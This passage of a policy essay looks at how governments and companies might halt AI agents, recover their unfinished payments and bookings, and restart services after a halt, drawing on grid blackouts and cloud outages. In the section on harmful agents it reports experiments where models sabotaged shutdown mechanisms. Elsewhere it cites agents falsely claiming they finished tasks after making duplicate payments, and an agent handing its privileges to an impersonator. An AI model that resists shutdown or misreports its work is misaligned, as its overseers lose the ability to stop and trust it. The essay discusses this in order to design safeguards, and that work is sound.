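The second trigger requires a disaster, while the third and fourth require no harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover an agent that buys the wrong filter to get a discount its owner never asked for. The bill's examples are more serious, such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, but they don't limit the definition.

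The incident must also have already occurred, so a jailbreak that someone might later use to do harm doesn't clearly fit any of the four triggers. The sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But the bill wouldn't repeal that law, so a future government could use it again.

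An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This test is narrower than the proportionality test courts apply to network shutdowns, because it weighs the measure against the incident but not against the harm to bystanders. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability, but need not when issuing an emergency order. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to consider that risk when shutting down its own model.

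The company would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as soon and as fully as practicable. The bill does not guarantee a warning before service stops. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and the data recording its operation.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A hospital or café that lost service would have no right under the bill to do either. A halt lasting a day or two could be over before the Secretary had to reply. A longer one could continue indefinitely, because the bill sets no time limit and no conditions for restarting.

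A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules, and up to $2 million for other violations. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is about two weeks of revenue from its AI system. There is no penalty for stopping too much, so a company unsure how to carry out a narrow order would have a strong reason to cut off everyone.

### Asking a court first

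In October 2026, Politico published a different draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

This is closer to what OHCHR recommends for network shutdowns, because a judge would decide before anyone lost service. It would also protect Anthropic, which had just lost two models to an order it considered unjustified. But the high threshold is a problem for smaller emergencies, such as agents stealing $20 million an hour, which would do serious harm without threatening a catastrophe. The company would also hold much of the evidence, so the government might struggle to prove its case quickly without a right to inspect the model.

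### Provider, regulator, minister or court

The comparison below is a judgment based on the network and AI cases, since no country has tried all four arrangements for AI agents.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Minutes or hours | Knows its model best but may not see harm elsewhere | Loses customers if it stops, and may face penalties if it doesn't | Mostly to owners and customers |
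| Regulator | Hours to weeks | Has specialists but relies on companies for evidence | May fear blame for doing nothing | Usually has to give reasons a court can review |
| Minister | Hours | Has intelligence reports but may lack technical staff | May gain politically from looking decisive | To parliament and voters, though evidence may stay secret |
| Court | Days to years, occasionally hours | Can hear both sides but may lack technical expertise | Usually has no stake in the outcome | Gives public reasons, and a higher court can overrule it |

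The provider is best placed to order a narrow halt because it can suspend an account before anyone else has read the evidence, but it shouldn't be the only one able to act. Perez found that rules on stopping AI often leave the company to judge whether the conditions for a stop have been met, even though it has money and a reputation to lose. Banks and hospitals that use a model may notice harm first, but under the EU's AI Act they can stop only their own use.

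Ministers can order a halt within hours, but a mistaken order takes effect just as quickly. A court is more independent, though its approval doesn't guarantee a narrow halt. A Russian court banned Telegram and a Spanish court let LaLiga choose which addresses to block, and both decisions led to large collateral damage. A judge therefore needs to examine how a halt will work as well as whom it is meant to stop.

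A combination would probably work better than any one of them. The provider could suspend suspicious accounts at once, and a regulator could order a wider halt that lapses after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it. India's rules already require confirmation within 24 hours, but from another official. Perez proposes similar orders that state their reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. People affected by an order would get a prompt review. But a judge with a day to decide may simply trust the government, especially if its evidence is secret.

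### An order to stop all agent payments for 24 hours

In this invented example, agents are stealing $250,000 an hour from cardholders. All of them use the same shopping program, which makes 2% of the country's agent payments. At 9 a.m., a minister orders the card networks to refuse every agent's payments for 24 hours. As in the earlier estimate, agents normally make 2 million payments a day, and stopping them all for a day causes a direct loss of $7.2 million.

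| Question | The minister's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | A law allows "any measure needed to protect the economy" | Fails, because it is too vague |
| Legitimate aim | To stop theft, with bank records as evidence | Passes |
| Necessity | The thefts are continuing, and refusing the payments should stop them | Passes, unless the agents can easily switch to bank transfers |
| Least restrictive means | The networks can recognize the faulty program, but nobody asked them | Fails |
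| Proportionality | The halt costs $7.2 million and prevents $6 million in theft | Fails |
| Time limit | 24 hours | Passes, if the minister can't keep renewing it |
| Review | The minister will answer complaints within five days | Fails, because the minister isn't independent |

Refusing only the faulty program's payments would prevent the same thefts at a direct cost of about $144,000, or 2% of $7.2 million. The revised order should also exempt medicine purchases by certified agents and let businesses seek a ruling after the halt ends. The networks need a way to confirm that the order came from the government, since a criminal with a forged order could stop every agent in the country.

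The blanket halt looks more reasonable if the thefts total $20 million an hour and the networks need a full day to identify the program. It could then prevent $480 million in theft, and no narrower measure would be ready in time. OHCHR's view that nothing justifies a blanket shutdown might not apply, because people could still use their cards themselves. That would make the halt more like blocking one service than cutting off the internet.

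Even then, the order would fail the first and last questions, because however large the thefts, the law would be vague and the minister would not be an independent judge. The legislature would have to settle both before the emergency.

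## Halting AI agents that are in the middle of a task

A halt can be lawful and well targeted and still stop agents halfway through a task. In an invented example, an importer's agent is buying $40,000 worth of espresso machines from a factory abroad. At 9 a.m. on Monday, it books space on a ship for $3,000. The importer can cancel the booking for free within 24 hours. At 10 a.m., the agent pays the factory a $12,000 deposit. A halt stops the agent at noon, before it has sent the customs papers, which are due by 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The ship sails on Wednesday morning.

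| | After 6 hours (6 p.m. Monday) | After 48 hours (noon Wednesday) |
|---|---|---|
| Freight, $3,000 | Free to cancel for another 15 hours | Owed, although the ship has left without the machines |
| Deposit, $12,000 | Paid, with the order on schedule | Paid, with the machines stuck at the factory |
| Customs papers | Due in 23 hours | 19 hours late |

The six-hour halt costs the importer nothing if the agent resumes the task where it stopped. The 48-hour halt costs it $3,000 in freight, and could also cost it the deposit if the factory cancels the order before the importer finds another ship. An employee could have prevented this by sending the papers, but nobody at the company knew that the agent had left anything unfinished. The reservation and the order had become orphaned commitments, which are payments, orders, bookings or promises that a halted agent has begun or made and no longer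 looks after.

Some of an agent's work may also continue after the agent is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that an agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or started a program that runs by itself. If the importer's agent had scheduled the remaining $28,000 payment for Wednesday, the bank might send it even though the machines had no transport. Stopping an agent can even trigger new activity if another program starts a task whenever the agent's regular signal stops.

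### One payment or two

Suppose instead that the halt comes a second after the agent sends the deposit, before any confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment failed, went through, or is still pending at the bank.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to the request. If the bank receives a second request with the same number, it doesn't pay again. The table shows how much the factory ends up with in each case.

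| What happened to the first payment | Agent pays again without a key | Agent pays again with the original key | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| It went through, but the confirmation got lost | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| It goes through later | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action by mistake. It put nine models through 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email, made requests fail in different ways, and counted the actions that were actually carried out. The six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was missing, because they checked for the first attempt before trying again. Their rate rose to 56% when the first request was still on its way, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and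 then the first request went through as well.

Offering a key for every request cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task, so the importer couldn't rely on the agent to report a double payment.

A long halt probably makes the check more reliable and the key less reliable, but neither study tested halts. In one of Li's experiments, requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through, and waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs. A six-hour halt would have outlasted all of those delays, although a real bank transfer can take longer.

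However, these keys expire. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) assumes that a service stores each key for 24 hours, after which having the key is no longer enough reason to retry. Under that rule, the importer's agent could safely resend the deposit after six hours. After 48 hours, the bank might treat the old key as a new one and pay another $12,000, so someone first has to find out what happened to the original payment.

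The model also shouldn't choose the key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the right key and an invalid one. It used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two related models always chose correctly. An ordinary program that stores the original key and attaches it automatically would avoid the problem.

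### Four steps to a safe recovery

1. Keep a durable log. The software that runs the agent should record each action before the agent takes it, then record the result. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that does this. If the agent stops before a result arrives, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the action on restarting. The agent must not be able to alter the log.

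2. Attach a key to every request that changes something, and store it in the log with its expiry time.

3. If the job can't continue, undo it in reverse order. A compensating action is a new action that offsets a completed one, such as a refund. Database researchers proposed this method in 1987 and called a chain of such steps a saga. The importer's agent paid the deposit only after it had a ship, so the saga method would first cancel the order and then the freight. If the importer canceled the freight first and the factory then refused to cancel the order, it would have machines and no ship. But the free cancellation ends at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the factory may take days to answer. The importer might therefore sensibly break the rule, which is a decision for a person.

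4. Check the outside world before resuming. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a small program that looks for the intended result before it lets an agent try again. After a halt, the importer's agent should ask the bank about the deposit, the factory about the order and the shipping company about the reservation. It should also find out whether an employee has already sent the customs papers by hand.

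Restoring the agent from a saved copy doesn't replace the last step. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested five systems that do this, using 347 recorded tasks, and found that recovery failures were common. Recurring causes included dependencies on outside services and effects that outlasted the interruption. A copy saved at 9:30 a.m. on Monday would contain the freight reservation but not the deposit, so the agent might pay it again.

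### How well recovery works in tests

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines a log with compensating actions, which undo earlier steps. When a step fails, RAC retries it, then uses a language model to find another way to do it. If that fails too, RAC undoes every completed step in reverse order. This requires a compensating action for each step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can supply these pairs, or a language model can guess them.

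In simulated customer service, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for ordinary agents. SagaLLM, another system, which plans the whole job in advance, scored about as well as RAC, but success in this test included safely handing the customer to a human. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

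In another test, closer to an interrupted purchase, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cleaned up properly in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, all three failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but canceling two flights is easy compared with reversing an international shipment.

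Two of RAC's design choices would be risky after a halt. Its rollback undoes everything, including a shipment the importer may still want. If RAC can't find a compensating action, it proceeds as if there was nothing to undo, so it would overlook a nonrefundable deposit. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, made to avoid raising errors over harmless actions such as printing text.

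In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) address uncertain outcomes directly. They built a program that tracks everything that might have happened, given the evidence so far. It rules out any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in even one of those possibilities. It then chooses among the remaining options, such as asking for more evidence, waiting, trying again, compensating or handing over to a person.

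In 37 simulated cases, the planning program could prove that the job was safely complete 28 times, as could three simpler methods with the same safety check. Compared with one of those methods, planning saved about 2% in simulated fees but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time instead of 0.14. Simply stopping left only two jobs provably complete, and those had been complete from the start. Good recovery rules therefore mattered much more than elaborate planning in these tests.

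In a second experiment, two small language models proposed the actions. They safely completed 30 of 58 runs with the planner's advice and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. The advice also reduced false claims of completion from 218 to 76. But Zhu and colleagues gave the planner a list of every possible outcome, including how future attempts might turn out. An importer wouldn't have such a list for its bank.

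Few systems offer even basic recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found 27, or about 6%, with any form of rollback. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's own memory, which wouldn't get a deposit back. None reported how often recovery from faulty stored information succeeded, or what resources it required. The review isn't exhaustive, but it searched specifically for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real.

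### What nobody can undo

Deleting an agent's copy of a sent email doesn't remove the message from the recipient's inbox or memory. A leaked password or trade secret can't be made secret again, although the owner can change the password. A deleted file with no backup can't be restored. If an agent sells someone's shares, buying them back may be slow and expensive, and the price may have moved. Authorities may accept late customs papers for a fee, but that doesn't undo the missed deadline.

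A refund only partly makes up for a mistake. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice. If the second $12,000 charge leaves the importer short on payday, returning it a week later won't help the staff whose wages were late. The refund can also get lost in the same way as the payment, so an agent that hears nothing back has a second uncertain outcome to resolve.

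Agents should leave irreversible steps until last where they can, and a person should approve any large irreversible steps. During a halt, whoever reads the log should check the unfinished irreversible steps first, because acting on them a few hours late may be useless.

### Stopping in order, like a chemical plant

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. If operators just cut the power, they can cause the toxic gas release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of the steps in advance. Perez notes that US rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", and that an international machinery standard distinguishes cutting the power at once from doing so after a controlled stop. He sees the same problem in AI agents, because each scheduled task and each instruction already sent needs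 closing in turn.

An ordered halt of the importer's agent could take half an hour. This timetable is inferred from the plant, and nobody has tested it on agents.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Refuse new tasks | The program rejects a request to buy coffee cups |
| Noon to 12:05 | Let short tasks finish | The bank confirms the deposit, so nobody has to guess |
| 12:05 to 12:30 | Hand over open commitments | An employee takes over the papers, the freight and the scheduled $28,000 payment |
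| 12:30 | Revoke access | The importer cancels the agent's passwords and keys |

Revoking access comes last because the program may need it to receive the bank's confirmation. If another program is set to act when the agent's signal stops, someone has to disable that program first.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the known effects, the unresolved possibilities, the remaining obligations and the next steps the recipient is allowed to take. The importer's handover could be four lines: the agent has paid the deposit, free cancellation ends at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, customs papers are due at 5 p.m., and the employee may send the papers but not order more machines. With that note, even the 48-hour halt should cause little loss beyond the employee's time.

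The recipient could also be another agent, if the halt covers only one model. *Do Not Restart* (2026) explains that a successor has to preserve what the first agent has settled and finish what is still open. Neither the original request nor the current state of the job necessarily shows what remains. If the successor decides for itself what remains, omissions are hard to detect, so the list of remaining work should come from the log and the importer's instructions.

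### A harmful agent would use the delay

An agent that is stealing money could steal more during that half hour, or copy itself to another server. Some models also resist being stopped. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish an assigned task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was among their standing instructions. In a different test with realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16%. These staged tests don't measure how often agents resist in ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's cooperation.

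An ordered halt doesn't have to rely on the agent. If an agent is suspect, the importer can immediately remove its power to pay, send messages and start programs. Ordinary software or an employee can then prepare the handover from the log. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, similarly proposes narrowing an agent's permissions as one alternative to blocking it completely. But removing these powers immediately prevents short tasks from finishing, so more payments will have uncertain outcomes.

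In the earlier card network example, letting the agents run for another half hour cost $5 million on average. If each orphaned shipment cost its owner $15,000, the delay would have to save at least 334 shipments to be worthwhile. Freezing payments at once and working from the logs would save many of the shipments without letting the theft continue.

Some agents instead obey too readily. In a case Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The program should verify who is ordering a halt and keep the log where the agent can't delete it.

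### Who has to keep the agent's promises

The importer usually owes the money, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't have debts. In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If the agent acted within its authority, the importer owes the shipping company $3,000 whether or not the agent is still running. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

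Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, a government order may excuse someone from a contractual duty if obeying the order makes the duty impracticable to perform. But an order that stops only AI agents probably wouldn't excuse the importer, whose staff could still send the papers themselves. The importer would have a better argument if it owed a payment that day and the order stopped all bank transfers. If a model provider stopped its service by choice, the importer would have no government order to rely on.

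Whether the importer could recover its losses from the provider would depend largely on their contract. Perez finds that the AI laws that require a way to stop a system don't settle liability for a wrongful stop. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever controls the environment an agent runs in should reverse the agent's effects when necessary, and that this may be the firm using the agent, the platform or both. Their guidance isn't law, and it wouldn't release the importer from its contract with the shipping company.

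The importer could negotiate some protection in advance. For example, its contracts could extend the shipping company's free cancellation period during a halt, or require the factory to hold the order for a week. But these terms couldn't change the customs deadline.

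## Restarting after a blanket halt

When a blanket halt ends, hundreds of thousands of agents may try to resume work in the same minute. The services they use may have run for years without ever having to start together. Some can't start until others are running, and a service that returns too early can fail again. Electricity companies plan for this problem because a grid that has gone completely dark can't simply be switched back on.

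### Starting a power grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can produce any. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few stations that can start without outside supply, a process called a black start. The Spanish power company Endesa explains in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* that the grid operator uses certain hydroelectric plants for this and divides the network into small islands.

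Each island has at least one power station and a few customers, and the station's output has to match their use from second to second. If they use too much, the generator slows down and may disconnect. Suppose a 100-megawatt station is supplying 70 megawatts, and a nearby town used 25 megawatts before the blackout. Reconnecting the whole town might black out the island again, because every refrigerator there has warmed up and will start running at once. Operators therefore add a few streets at a time.

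Grid operators also have to match two islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, before joining them. European grids run at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. If one island runs at 50 hertz and the other at 50.1, their cycles line up only once every ten seconds. Operators bring the frequencies and voltages close together, then connect the islands when their cycles line up, because a badly timed connection can damage generators. The combined island can supply more customers and help start stations that need outside power.

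### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m., which affected about 55 million people, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). Rising voltage had made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. An automatic defense then cut off some customers, as it would in an ordinary power shortage. Bialek notes that this made the excess voltage worse, although the grid would have collapsed anyway.

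Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, restored power to its first substation ten minutes after the collapse, using a line from France (Red Eléctrica, 2025). By 3:30 p.m., eight black-start islands were running in Spain, according to *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (Power Peak Digest, 2025). The evening figures below come from the trade publication Enlit and from *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin et al., 2025).

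| Time in Spain | Substations with power | Demand restored |
|---|---|---|
| 7:37 p.m. | 45% | 20% |
| 11 p.m. | 70% | 51% |
| 7 a.m. the next day | 100% | 99.95% |

Four nuclear reactors that had been supplying nearly 3.4 gigawatts shut down automatically. When outside power fails, a reactor's safety equipment runs on diesel generators, according to Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026). Linnert and colleagues found that the reactors took no part in the restoration. Gas plants instead raised their output from about 5 gigawatts to 12. At noon the next day, solar plants were still delivering about half of what forecasters had expected.

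*Anatomy of a Blackout*, in Power Magazine, reports that after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, attempts to restore separate islands of power from local stations failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas. Some black-start stations, which are meant to start without outside power, were hard to start, and solar panels that nobody could control made some islands unstable. Local network companies and power stations also lost their phone links, although the national operators' own systems kept working. Lusa (2025) reported that Portugal also had failed starts, but that two of its black starts succeeded.

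Spain recovered within 16 hours despite these failures, partly because France and Morocco could still supply power. Linnert and colleagues report up to 2 gigawatts from France and 900 megawatts from Morocco. A halt that stopped every model provider or card network at once could be harder to recover from, because none would be left running to help the others. That is an inference, but it is a reason to keep at least one provider running if that is safe.

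The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years. It also recommended that operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of phone service that doesn't rely on public networks. These recommendations are voluntary.

### Cold starts in computing

A computer service usually restarts in a worse state than it was in when it stopped. Many services keep a cache, a store of recently used data that they can read quickly. If the cache normally answers 90% of requests, the database behind it handles the other 10%. If the cache is empty after a restart, the database gets every request, ten times its usual load.

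Logins and security certificates can also expire while a service is off, as certificates on some Iranian servers did during the 2026 shutdown. Suppose 600,000 agents use logins that last an hour. The agents normally renew at different times, averaging about 167 renewals a second. After a six-hour halt, every login has expired and all the agents need a new one immediately.

Circular dependencies are a third difficulty. A login service may need a database that won't open until someone logs in. Nobody notices the problem while both are running, but once both have stopped, neither can start without the other.

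Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours on October 4, 2021. The Facebook executive Santosh Janardhan described the failure in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). A command sent during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centers from each other. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook still worked, but they were designed to withdraw their own routes if they couldn't reach the data centers, so they disappeared from the internet too. The engineers' usual repair tools needed the same network, so the company had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security slowed them down.

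Facebook's engineers restored services in stages when the network returned, because power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden rise could have endangered the electrical equipment and the caches. They had practiced bringing back large parts of the system in drills, and the restart caused no further widespread failure.

Google's restart on June 12, 2025, went less smoothly. Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorized, had crashed worldwide because of a faulty policy record. According to Google's incident report, copied in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they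 overloaded their shared database. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

The Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, and the original fault accounts for at most 40 minutes of that. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some had also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google's cloud.

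### 600,000 agents try again

A retry surge is the burst of repeated requests that a service receives when it comes back online. Suppose 600,000 agents are waiting for a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second, and each agent retries every 10 seconds. They send 60,000 requests a second, six times what the service can handle.

If the service could instantly refuse the requests it had no room for, it would serve 10,000 agents a second and clear most of them within a minute. But many services put extra requests in a queue. The queue grows by 50,000 a second, so after two seconds it holds 100,000 requests, or ten seconds of work. Any agent that joins after that gives up and sends a new request before its answer arrives, so the service ends up working at full speed on requests that nobody is waiting for. About 120,000 agents got through at the start, and the other 480,000 are stuck.

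The remedy is to stagger the agents. If each one waits a random time of up to five minutes, their first attempts arrive at an average of 2,000 a second, which leaves room for 8,000 other requests a second. An agent whose attempt fails should wait longer before each retry, such as 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, with some randomness added so that agents that failed together don't all retry at once. Engineers call this randomized exponential backoff, and Service Control lacked it in Iowa.

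Five minutes may still be too short for AI agents, because an agent coming back from a halt should check its unfinished tasks before it does anything new. If that takes five requests per agent, the average rises from 2,000 requests a second to 10,000, which leaves the service no spare capacity. Spreading the agents over 15 minutes would lower the average to about 3,300.

The service's operator can't count on every agent to wait as asked, because thousands of companies write the programs that run agents. Some agents also respond to a failure by trying another tool or supplier, which moves the surge somewhere else. The operator therefore needs to limit how many requests the service accepts.

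### Overload that outlasts its cause

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of collapse in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a brief fault overloads a system, and a side effect of the overload, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues call a system "vulnerable" if it is working normally but is busy enough for a trigger to cause such a failure, and "stable" if it would recover by itself.

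Suppose the same service normally receives 7,000 new requests a second, below its limit of 10,000, and each agent makes up to three attempts per request. If a fault makes every request fail for a minute, the load rises to 21,000 a second. After engineers repair the fault, the overload still makes requests time out, and the timeouts cause more retries. To be sure of breaking this loop, the operator has to reduce new requests to about 3,300 a second, less than half the normal rate, so that even three attempts at each would fit within the limit.

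Metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original fault is gone, regularly cause serious outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud over a decade to them. Amazon's October 2025 outage also included an overload of this kind, when the database's return swamped the system that manages servers.

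### Letting users back in stages

After the power failure at its London data center in October 2026, Google Cloud had electricity back in the halls by 8:20 a.m. but didn't start readmitting traffic until 11:45. Many storage devices needed recovery after the sudden loss of power, and engineers held back services that would have made that recovery harder. They then prioritized customers' existing work and let customers create new machines only later.

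An early improvement after a restart may not last. About 45% of the installations of Looker, Google's data analysis software, had stopped responding. A restart reduced the share to about 15% within two hours, but trouble in a service Looker runs on pushed it back up to 35%. It then stayed near 20% for several hours.

Even a successful restart can leave a backlog. When a network failure hit Google's Oregon region in August 2026, engineers restored traffic in stages and checked services along the way. Core services recovered in 2 hours and 22 minutes, but some others still had to work through their backlogs (Google Cloud, 2026). An agent's backlog could contain orders that its owner no longer wants.

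On February 27, 2026, a faulty setting reduced the capacity of a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models share. Cloud customers got overload errors for nearly two hours, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. A model provider ending a halt should therefore make sure its safety filters, as well as its models, can handle the returning traffic. Otherwise it may have to choose between staying offline and letting agents back in without the filter.

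### A restart order for an agent economy

Nobody has restarted an agent economy, so the restart order below and its tests are inferences. The order assumes that engineers have fixed the fault or can keep the dangerous agents off, and that the engineers' own phones, monitoring and emergency logins still work.

| Step | Evidence needed first | Step back if | What the inference rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
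| 1. Identity | Staff can get in with emergency logins, and the list of blocked agents is complete | A blocked agent gets in | Google's 2025 outage |
| 2. Records | Permitted test agents can log in and blocked ones can't | Two records of the same order disagree | The London restart |
| 3. Payments | Records of past payments match the banks' | Anyone is charged twice | Tests of duplicate actions by agents |
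| 4. Agents, in batches | Questions about old payments get correct answers, and the safety filters have spare capacity | Retries rise while finished tasks fall | Cloud restarts and the Gemini outage |

The identity service comes first because the other services rely on it to check which agent is making a request and what that agent may do. In June 2025, Google's cloud had trouble authorizing requests, which disrupted many services that relied on it, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). Persona, which verifies people's identities for other firms, was one of the companies that went down. An identity service for agents might also depend on a cloud that is waiting for an identity check, so its operator should look for that circular dependency before a halt.

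After a blanket halt, an identity check should refuse any agent it can't verify, and a hospital's certified agent should have a separate way in. Google plans to repair Service Control by making it "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. That makes sense for checks on how much a customer is using, but an identity check that failed open after a halt would readmit the harmful agents along with the rest.

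Records come back before payments so that an agent can check what it has already done. The payment rail could then reopen in two stages, first allowing lookups of old payments and later accepting new ones. This is the least supported of the four steps, because the evidence comes from simulations in which agents repeated actions by mistake, not from restarting a real payment rail. If the halt covered only agents, people would have kept using the rail, and this step would apply only to agents' access.

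Anthropic's two withdrawn models also came back in stages in 2026, but the stages followed government decisions about security, so they are not evidence of how to avoid an overload.

### How large the first batch should be

A small first batch limits the damage if the repair has failed, but it may be too small to reveal the failure. In the earlier example, 500 of a million agents were harmful, or one in 2,000. If the repair did nothing and the operator readmits 600 agents at random, the batch has a 74% chance of containing no harmful agents. With 6,000 agents, the chance is 5%. A quiet hour with 6,000 agents is therefore much better evidence that the repair worked, provided a harmful agent would do something noticeable within the hour.

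Some faults take longer to appear, like the expiring logins in the clinic example. An agent that places orders once a week might do nothing during that hour, so the operator could have it place a test order.

Readmitting the simplest agents first would make the test results look better than they should, while starting with the most urgent would help the people who need them but also expose those people to any remaining fault. A reasonable compromise is to leave urgent work with whatever substitute handled it during the halt, and to choose the first batch at random from the remaining agents.

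### Stepping back without starting over

If a restarted batch goes wrong, the operator should be able to remove it without stopping everything again. When local black starts failed in Galicia and Andalusia, Spain's operators kept power on in the areas that already had it and used those areas to restore the others. The staff watching the batch need advance permission to reverse it, because a surge can build up in seconds and a new order could take hours.

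A growing queue can be harmless if the service is also finishing more tasks. If the queue grows while fewer tasks finish, the service may be entering a metastable failure, and the operator should cut new requests sharply. If a service restored earlier has trouble, as happened with Looker, that is a reason to pause and repair it before adding more agents.

Restarting agents in batches prolongs the collateral damage, because the later batches stay halted while engineers watch the first. In the card network example, a blanket halt did $15 million of collateral damage an hour, so watching a first batch of 1% for an hour would cost nearly that much. If a relapse would mean another four-hour halt, costing $60 million, the extra hour is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a relapse by at least about 25 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm the agents themselves would do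 in a relapse, which would justify a longer watch. Ten minutes may be enough if engineers have found the fault and tested the repair, but an hour is probably too short if they only know that the trouble stopped when the agents did.
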